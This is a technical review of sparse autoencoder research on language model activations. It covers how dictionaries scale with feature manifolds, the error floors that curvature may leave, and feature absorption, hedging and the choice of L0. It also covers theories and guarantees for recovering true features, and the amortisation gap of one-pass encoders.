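Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe the circle, but the SAEs kept lowering their loss by spreading dozens of latents around it, each firing on a short arc. A researcher learns little from yet another latent on the same circle, and in a dictionary of fixed width it leaves one fewer latent for rarer features.

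To see how far this could go, they treated training as a problem of allocating $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ occurs on a share of inputs $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that rare features are rarer still. If the SAE spends $n_i$ latents on that feature, its remaining loss is $n_i^{-\beta}$. The total loss is $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$, and it is lowest when one more latent would help every feature equally, which gives

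$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

In the benign regime, $\alpha < \beta$, common features are soon described well enough, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. In the harmful regime, $\beta < \alpha$, common manifolds keep taking up a fixed share of all latents, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times wider finds only 25 times as many features. Even one manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and the others needed one latent each, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

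Reconstruction error does not level off in either regime. In the harmful one it keeps falling as $N^{-\beta}$, so the curve could look smooth even when most new latents describe features already in the dictionary.

The regime depends on the shape of the manifolds. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions had a $\beta$ of only about 0.05, and some used 10,000 latents without levelling off. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. This makes $\beta$ effectively infinite, which puts the SAEs in the benign regime. Varying distance is also more realistic, since real features fire at varying strengths and researchers have seen such variation in the circular features of language models.

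The value of $\alpha$ is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that the frequencies fall with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. They read this as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5–0.7. But their formula gives an exponent of $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, outside the range the model covers. They also guess 0.07–0.34, based on the scaling exponents of language models. All of the positive estimates exceed 0.05, so hollow manifolds would put SAEs in the harmful regime whichever of them was right.

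Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of crowding in real dictionaries, where latents that share a small manifold should point in nearly the same direction. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents did. Some SAEs had 10–100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one case they examined, all those neighbours were dead. An SAE trained on the image classifier Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, though these could be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. For language models, the evidence leans towards the benign regime, but they leave the question open.

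### Curvature and the floor across layers

Manifolds could also directly produce something like an error floor. On any one token, the active latents can only reconstruct points in a flat space. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a flat approximation touches the surface at one point and deviates from it by about $\kappa d^2 / 2$ at a distance $d$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. More latents allow smaller flat pieces, but halving the spacing between pieces on an $m$-dimensional surface requires about $2^m$ times as many pieces, or roughly 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions.

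*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) tested this idea on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated the curvature and the number of local dimensions of the activations in each layer. Reconstruction improved with width at very different rates in different layers. The exponent at $k = 50$ was within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' 0.181 near the depth they had used in GPT-4, but it was lower in the middle layers. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Geometry also predicted the exponents of blocks of layers left out of the fit, while curves based only on depth predicted them poorly.

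Zaher and colleagues could fit floors at only six layers because the other layers had too few dictionary widths. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and more local dimensions had higher floors. Adding a floor also changed the fitted exponents considerably. In three layers of the 2B model, a power law without a floor gave exponents between 0.12 and 0.23, which suggested that width helped much less in some layers than in others. With a floor, all three had exponents of 0.38–0.40. The part of the error that width can reduce therefore shrank at nearly the same rate in all three layers, and they differed mainly in how much error remained.

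Since curvature and dimension rise together in real models, the team also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, since 32 latents can fire and the surfaces have at most 16 dimensions.

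The artificial experiment is good evidence that curvature can leave residual error, but the Gemma floors are weaker evidence that it does so in language models. There are only six floors, and Gemma Scope's training budgets grew more slowly than its widths, so the widest SAEs are the furthest from convergence. Undertraining them flattens the error curve just as a floor would. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider of the two available SAEs had the higher error at $k = 50$, which is impossible under any scaling law of this form.

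### Latents that affect the output

Extra latents could improve reconstruction and still add little that influences the model's predictions. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tried to measure how many directions in a layer matter to the output. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the activation, and let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $J^\top J$, scaled to sum to 1. They define causal dimensionality as

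$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\Big)$$

(They also use the letter $\kappa$, but here it is unrelated to curvature.) $\kappa$ equals $m$ if $m$ directions matter equally and the rest not at all, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. It can't exceed the number of dimensions in the activation.

Computing this exactly takes too much compute, so Sarkar and Deka counted causally active latents instead. They used seven SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 16,384 to about 1 million and the same average sparsity. They estimated each latent's average effect on the output over 200 text excerpts, using a gradient approximation, and counted a latent as causally active if its effect exceeded a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in the narrowest SAE passed.

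| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | | | 64× |
| Latents that fire on more than 1 token in 10,000 | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6× |
| Causally active latents | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35× |

The gap between the last two rows is far larger than the sampling error, since the 95% interval for the growth in causally active latents runs from 3.9 to 4.9. But the gap is hard to interpret. The same number of latents fire on each token in every SAE, so latents in the widest SAE fire on average 64 times less often than those in the narrowest. A latent's score is its average effect over all inputs, so a latent with a large effect on rare inputs can fall below the threshold. Splitting can also lower the count, because when two specific latents replace one general latent, both may fall below the threshold. Sarkar and Deka suspect that splitting caused a dip in the count at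 65,536 latents. In one of their controls, replacing the trained encoder with a random projection raised the count more than ninefold, so the count depends heavily on how the encoder activates latents.

They also fitted a saturating curve and estimated that the count would level off at about 1,990, close to the 2,304 dimensions of the activation. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, which is too wide to show a ceiling. They report the same count for Gemma 2 9B at the smallest width, but resetting the threshold to 2% for each model guarantees this match. The firm result is that, as the dictionary widens, the number of latents with a large average effect grows much more slowly than the total number of latents.

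### Dense structure or an artefact of the recipe

The floor can't be a true limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything. Gao and colleagues suggested that part of the activation is unstructured noise, and tested this by training SAEs on Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. At the slower rate, halving the error takes $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as many latents. The error from a noise component would therefore look constant over any range of widths that anyone could train.

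A constant floor is hard to distinguish from a very slow decline with existing data. Zaher and colleagues compared their formula, which has a floor, with three alternatives, one of which replaces the floor with a second power law. The formula with a floor scored best at five of the six layers, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. But they had at most seven widths per layer, and the widest SAEs were undertrained, so the result is better evidence of which formula is convenient than of what happens at a billion latents.

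Others attribute more of the error to training, and data selection is their best example. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 using only medical text, about 50 million tokens. These explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at comparable sparsity, and a linear map could predict less of their error. So an SAE trained on a narrow domain can learn some of the structure that a general dictionary misses. The remaining error was smaller but more purely nonlinear. The comparison doesn't show where error levels off, because O'Neill and colleagues raised the number of active latents along with the width, and because a medical dictionary avoids much of the problem by describing less of the model.

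Undertraining could plausibly explain some of the flattening in Gemma Scope, but not the floor for GPT-4, which Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs trained to convergence. A better encoder removes only a few percent of the error. The training recipe probably accounts for some of the floor's height, and the rest probably comes from structure that a small number of directions can't express, whether noise, curvature or something else. That part is structural for an SAE with a fixed small $k$ at any practical width, though not for dictionaries in general.

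A wider SAE will probably pick up more of the missing linear features but leave most of the nonlinear error in middle layers unchanged. It is harder to predict how far a new recipe could lower the floor. The GPT-4 fit covers only TopK and the Gemma 2 fits cover only JumpReLU, so neither shows how changing the recipe would affect the floor on the same model.

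## General features that split or lose cases to specific ones

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, but its individual latents can become less reliable. Sometimes several specific latents replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but no longer activates on some of its cases, which more specific latents represent instead.

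Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with an uppercase "L". Anyone who wants to detect both kinds of token can find the two latents and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent looks right on every example where it fires.

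### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Consider two features, "starts with S" and "snake". The second never occurs without the first, so "starts with S" is the parent and "snake" the child. Suppose their directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and both features always have strength 1. Then "sun" gives the activation $p$, and "snake" gives $p + c$. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both words perfectly in two ways:

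- Separate latents: one fires on every S word and writes $p$, and the other fires on "snake" and writes $c$.
- Absorption: one fires on every S word except "snake" and writes $p$, and the other fires on "snake" and writes $p + c$.

If every decoder direction must have length 1, the absorbing latent has to fire at strength $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ to write $p + c$. Let 5% of inputs be "snake" and 20% be other S words:

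| Input | Share | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed | Sum of activations, separate | Sum of activations, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other S words | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "snake" | 5% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Everything else | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. Under an L1 penalty the loss is $0.30\lambda$ with separate latents and $0.27\lambda$ with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove a gradual version of this result, without fixing the decoder lengths. They subtract a share $\delta$ of the child from what the parent's latent reads, and add the same share of the parent to what the child's latent writes. Reconstruction stays perfect, and the average sum of activations is

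$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent does. The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so training pushes towards full absorption. More compute would only bring the SAE closer to that solution.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still improve reconstruction when $k$ is small. It frees one of the $k$ slots for active latents on "snake", and the SAE can use that slot to reconstruct something else.

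The toy experiments in *A is for Absorption* matched the proof's prediction. With four independent features, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. When the parent's strength varied between inputs, absorption became partial. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had full strength, and turned off when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. An absorbing latent adds a fixed proportion of the parent, so it can't follow changes in the parent's strength, and the SAE uses the parent's own latent to correct the difference.

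### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using spelling, because the first letter of a token is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activations, then found the latents that best matched each probe in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent was less aligned with the S probe (its cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's), but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. That effect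 vanished when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and no SAE detected first letters as well as the probes did. Their count is conservative because it requires the letter's own latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. The count also doesn't work after layer 17, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

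### What happens as dictionaries widen

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven recipes under the same training conditions in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of eight measures. For absorption, they measured how much of the first-letter direction in the reconstruction comes from latents other than the letter's own. This measure also detects partial absorption.

Absorption got worse with width, including from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, for the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal recipes. P-anneal uses a penalty that moves gradually from L1 towards L0. Matryoshka SAEs showed "only minor degradation". Absorption also got worse with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries, up to a million latents. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores improved with width, so a researcher who checked only those would miss the problem.

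Every SAE in the seven-recipe comparison was trained on 500 million tokens, so the widest were probably the furthest from convergence. Undertraining is unlikely to explain the trend, because more training data does not systematically reduce absorption. Researchers have questioned the reliability of some of the benchmark's scores, but the absorption result has a clear mechanism and agrees with the earlier first-letter study. Raising L0 also reduced absorption, as the mechanism predicts.

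Tests on first letters cover only a narrow set of features. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents of all kinds without needing labels. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 passages on which it fires, asked for ten similar passages, and measured sensitivity as the share of the new passages that also made the latent fire. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

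To check whether the generated passages were the problem, human judges compared some that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages, so the latents were missing relevant cases. Even among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a million-latent SAE, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages.

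The comparison across widths is less reliable than these checks. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when the passage was cut short. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The decline remained after they controlled for how often latents fire, but nobody knows how the excluded latents would have scored.

Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAEBench recipes, including Matryoshka. Matryoshka SAEs show little absorption on the first-letter test, so either they have absorption on features that test doesn't cover, or something besides absorption also makes latents miss cases. The sensitivity score doesn't identify the cause.

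### How Matryoshka training keeps the parent

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct each activation, so the loss rises when a parent latent fails to fire on one of its specific cases. Suppose the parent latent, for "starts with S", belongs to the smallest dictionary and the latent for "snake" only to the full one. If the parent latent does not fire on "snake", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of $p + c$ and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent fires.

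With an L1 penalty at both levels, the total loss on "snake" is $2 + 1.41\lambda$ with absorption and $1 + 3\lambda$ with separate latents, so absorption has the higher loss when $\lambda$ is below about 0.63. An ordinary SAE has no error term for the small dictionary, so absorption has the lower loss at any positive $\lambda$.

Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including names such as Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a complete latent for female names as well as separate ones for Lily and Sue. Matryoshka SAEs also reduced splitting in Gemma 2 2B. At 40 active latents per token, they needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK SAEs.

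Besides explaining slightly less variance, Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train with five nested dictionaries. At higher L0, replacing activations with the reconstructions hurt the language model's predictions about as much as with the other recipes, so the lost variance may have little effect on them. But Karvonen and colleagues found that above 200 active latents Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the alternatives. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, encourage a hierarchy without the nested loss, using an encoder based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over.

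### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE can fail in another way, by mixing a general feature and a specific one in the same latent. If the SAE in the snake example has only one latent, and that latent writes exactly $p$, it gets the other S words right but misses $c$ on "snake", for an average squared error of 0.050. Pointing the latent along $p + 0.24c$ reduces the error to 0.038, but the latent then matches neither feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies and got almost the same mixture, with the child's component about a quarter the size of the parent's.

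This is called hedging. Unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity objective and gets worse as dictionaries widen, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as they narrow. It can also occur without a strict hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. A stronger L1 penalty can prevent hedging between weakly correlated features, but it doesn't help when features form a hierarchy or tend not to occur together.

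To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new latent represents, so they measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In one example, a new latent for CSS style sheets took part of its direction from a latent for the HTML attribute that links them. Hedging was severe at 4,096 latents and below, and declined as width increased to 65,536 but never reached zero. Even very wide dictionaries miss some features, so some hedging probably remains in all of them.

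Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse, and Matryoshka training likewise reduces absorption but increases hedging in its inner dictionaries. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso reduced this conflict by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent latent's encoder direction and hedging adds some, so the two roughly cancel with the right weight. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the standard SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures. The right weights differ between features, though, so no single set can balance every parent and child.

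### Choosing how many latents fire

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can mix features together if too few latents are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with 50 features in 100 dimensions, 11 of which were active on average. They gave the SAE 50 latents and varied L0, the average number of latents that fire on each input. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but still got many latents right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features.

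The mixtures reduced reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right directions had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved it away from that solution.

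This is a problem for the usual way of comparing training recipes, which is to choose the SAE with the lower reconstruction error at the same L0. Below the true L0, that test would reject a perfect dictionary. For the same reason, the lower explained variance of Matryoshka SAEs is not, by itself, evidence that their latents are worse.

The right L0 is known for artificial data but not for real activations, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in the toy model. On Gemma 2 2B, the suggested L0 was also where a few latents best detected labelled concepts. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. That fits the SAEBench and sensitivity results,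 where raising L0 reduced absorption and made latents miss fewer cases.

A language model may not have one correct L0, as the toy model does. The toy activations were made entirely of perpendicular feature directions, while real activations seem to contain curved or dense structure that no small set of directions captures. An SAE might need more active latents to reconstruct a real activation than there are features worth naming. In the toy model, an SAE still finds the right features when training starts with L0 too high and lowers it to the true value, but stays partly wrong when L0 starts too low, so starting high is safer when the right value is uncertain.

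### The case that lost parents return

The results so far suggest that wider dictionaries gain specific features but lose general ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that an ordinary SAE with enough latents and a suitable $k$ should recover both.

They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, which they call atoms, and no two different sums of that size give the same activation. They then ask what an SAE with $m$ latents learns when $m$ is smaller than $M$. It could fill its dictionary with blends of atoms. Their recovery principle shows that it must instead recover every atom that is common enough, meaning that

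$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, the atoms are sorted from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. As $m$ grows the sum shrinks, and more atoms pass the test.

Suppose trees and sidewalks often appear together. A single latent for both saves space, but it fails on a tree without a sidewalk. An SAE would then need a second latent to subtract the sidewalk, so one latent for each would have been better from the start.

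The proof needs several conditions besides exact sparse sums:

- The SAE must use the true number of active atoms, $K$.
- Its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible.
- Each atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom.
- The strengths of the active atoms must vary over a continuous range.

The guarantee is also weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as $\sqrt m$, so a dictionary 100 times wider is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the guarantee covers.

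A hierarchy breaks the third condition, since "snake" never occurs without "starts with S". Peng and colleagues therefore prove separately that, for common enough families of one parent and two children, a large SAE has one latent that fires on the parent's cases and one for each child. The latents' directions may not match the atoms, because some of the parent's direction can move between latents without changing when they fire.

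This is compatible with the proof that absorption lowers the loss, because the two results rest on different assumptions. In the absorption proof, parent and child always have strength 1, so an inactive parent latent doesn't increase reconstruction error. In the newer theorem, the strengths vary, so a child's latent can't supply the right amount of the parent every time. With $k$ set to the true number of active features, the SAE also gains nothing by activating one fewer latent. When $k$ is too small, absorption lowers the loss again.

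The theory also describes how a parent feature could disappear and come back as the dictionary grows. If the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat", an SAE with one latent learns a blend dominated by "pet", which fires on both animals. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent the parent and each child.

### Testing the theory from 512 to 131,072 latents

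Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine widths on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They matched latents one to one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between directions. Of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead, 59.7% and 66.4% did. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components, which have no sparsity constraint, shared at most 15%.

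These figures are strong evidence that widening a dictionary doesn't simply replace its latents with finer ones, but they are weaker evidence against absorption, because a parent's latent can keep its direction and still stop firing on some cases. Even a latent that writes equal parts of "starts with S" and "snake" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the 0.7 threshold for a match. The activation test is stricter, but it used the same threshold. If a rare latent always fires at the same strength, a copy that misses half the cases still has a correlation of about 0.71 with it.

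The tests on labelled hierarchies address absorption more directly. The researchers used word prefixes, cities grouped by region, and biological species, and looked for the latent that best detected each category. At every level of all three hierarchies, average detection was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The prefix "a" disappeared and returned much as the theory predicts. The table shows how often the main "a" latent for Gemini fired on words with four longer prefixes:

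| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the SAEs also differed in $k$, which rose from 32 in the narrowest to 128 in the widest. When the researchers gave the narrow SAEs the same $k$ as the widest, the dip disappeared. So in this example too small a $k$ caused the loss, and width alone doesn't explain the recovery. This is stronger evidence for the claim that $k$ matters than for the prediction that lost parents return as dictionaries grow.

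The persistence result is more robust, since it also appeared with $k$ fixed at 128, but it comes from embedding models. SAEs for chat models usually work on the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and updates for every token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing it next. Its activations carry spelling, grammar and plans for later words as well as meaning, so the number of features could be much larger and the right $k$ different. The requirement that activations be exact sparse sums may also fail there, given how much error remains in SAEs for GPT-4 and Gemma.

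The existing evidence from residual streams goes against the theory, since absorption in Gemma Scope was still rising at a million latents. This may be because those SAEs let too few latents fire. To settle this, researchers would need to train SAEs on a chat model's residual stream across a wide range of widths, vary $k$ separately, and measure how many of a parent feature's cases its latent misses. If the theory applies to residual streams, then at some $k$, absorption should stop rising and then fall as the dictionary widens. If absorption keeps rising at every reasonable $k$, ordinary SAEs will need a different objective, such as the Matryoshka loss, to keep their general features.

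## Hidden features that dictionaries miss when the right answer is known

When an SAE seems to miss a feature of a language model, it is hard to prove that the feature was there. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose. On such data, an SAE can fail by learning the wrong directions, or by learning the right ones but still getting wrong which features are active and how strongly.

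### Wrong strengths from the right directions

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that, in general, an SAE recovers the true features exactly only when they are so sparse that hardly any input contains more than one.

One of their examples has three directions at 120° to each other, like the one from Shi and colleagues, but with true strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions and uses them for both reading and writing. Each latent then receives its own feature's strength minus half of each of the other two:

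- Latent 1 receives 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3.
- Latent 2 receives 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.
- Latent 3 receives 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero.

Only one latent fires, at less than half the true strength. No decoder could reliably recover the true strengths from the activation, because equal amounts of the three features cancel out, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the true ones. But a decoder that searched for the sparsest explanation would return those values and find two of the three features, while the SAE finds one.

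The readout is exact when only one feature is active, which is why extreme sparsity helps. The proof of exact recovery also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. A space with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ such directions, which is probably far fewer than a language model uses.

Cui and colleagues also argue that the true directions minimise the SAE's loss when overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons. This argument is less secure because their loss has no sparsity penalty. Without one, four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, whatever the features are. So the example shows how an SAE with the right directions can fail, but not that training would produce those directions.

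The remedy they propose starts from the fact that an SAE's loss measures errors in the activation, where errors in different features can cancel. In the example, the squared errors in the three strengths add up to 0.50, while the squared error in the activation is only 0.03. Their weighted SAE minimises

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2 (h_i - \hat h_i)^2$$

with smaller weights $\gamma_i$ on the activation dimensions that mix more features. In a real model nobody knows how mixed each dimension is, so they use variance as a stand-in and give high-variance dimensions more weight.

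On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighting brought the estimated strengths closer to the true ones when the features were not very sparse. On the small language model Pythia-160M, it raised automated interpretability scores in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Those scores measure how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, so the increase suggests cleaner latents but can't show that they match the model's own features. The weighting also can't restore information that the activation has lost.

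### Conditions that guarantee recovery

The outlook for learning the right directions is better. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that one SAE training algorithm recovers every feature direction in a suitable artificial world. During training, the algorithm adjusts each latent's bias, a constant added to its input, so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't die. A negative bias can keep a latent off when it receives only weak interference from other features. Cui and colleagues leave biases out of their analysis.

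Like Peng and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee assumes that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of features, which is doubtful for language models. It also requires non-negative feature strengths and sets further conditions on the data and training, but it allows more features than dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained a practical version of their method on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It reconstructed activations well, but nobody can check whether the directions it found in these models are the true ones.

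A different kind of theorem asks whether a network's activations preserve the features in recoverable form at all. In *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026), the network is a classifier whose labels depend on sparse hidden variables. At the optimum of the classifier's training, a decoder can recover every variable if three conditions hold:

- At most $k$ variables are active on any input.
- No combination of $2k$ or fewer of their directions cancels out.
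- The layer has enough dimensions for everything the labels depend on.

The number $2k$ appears because two codes with $k$ active variables each can differ in up to $2k$ places. If those differences cancel, both codes give the same activation. The three directions at 120° sum to zero, so they satisfy the condition only for $k = 1$. A decoder restricted to nonnegative strengths can also handle two active variables.

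In the experiments, sparse decoding recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly when the researchers used the variables' true values to fit it. Recovery was weaker when the method had to learn the directions from activations alone. The average correlation between each true variable and the recovered variable matched to it was then about 0.86 with one active variable, and it fell as more became active. Zhou and Klindt offer the theorem as an explanation for why SAEs work, but this test used classical dictionary learning, not an SAE. A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token, but nobody has shown that its features meet the theorem's conditions.

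### One pass or a search for each input

An SAE's encoder computes every latent in one pass, using the same formula for all inputs. Classical sparse coding instead solves a new optimisation problem for each activation $h$. Given a dictionary $D$, it looks for the code $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 \|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A common algorithm for this, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. At each step it adjusts all of them together to reduce the error, then shrinks them slightly and sets the smallest to zero. It typically takes 100–300 steps. A latent active in early steps can drop out later, when other latents reconstruct the activation better.

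Replacing the search with a learned formula is known as amortisation, because the cost of training the formula is spread over all later inputs. The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. To see where it comes from, take two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, whose directions have a dot product of 0.5:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One pass along each direction | 1.4 | 1.3 |
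| Matching pursuit, one latent at a time | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Joint search with a negligible penalty | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The one-pass encoder counts the shared part twice. Matching pursuit gives all of the shared part to the first latent it picks and doesn't revise that choice in the second step.

An encoder could fix this pair by reading along directions that differ from the decoder's. But O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no one-pass encoder can fix every pair when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose an encoder returned the right strengths for every input with up to two active features. When features 1 and 2 are both active, latent 1 computes the sum of a contribution from each. Feature 1 alone already gives the right answer, so feature 2 must contribute nothing. The same holds for every pair, so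 each of the $N$ latents must respond to one feature and ignore all the others. That requires $N$ independent readings of the activation, but the activation has only $M$ numbers, which is fewer than $N$.

The proof covers ReLU encoders, and the same argument works for TopK and JumpReLU, which also pass the values of active latents through unchanged. This gap is structural for one-pass encoders, so more data can't remove it. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and a latent might fire on exactly the right inputs at strengths that are only slightly off.

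O'Neill and Klindt tested how well different methods recover feature strengths in a small artificial dataset with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer recovered the strengths nearly 10% better than the one-pass encoder, and optimising each input separately did better still. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10%. These SAEs used an L1 penalty, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for newer designs.

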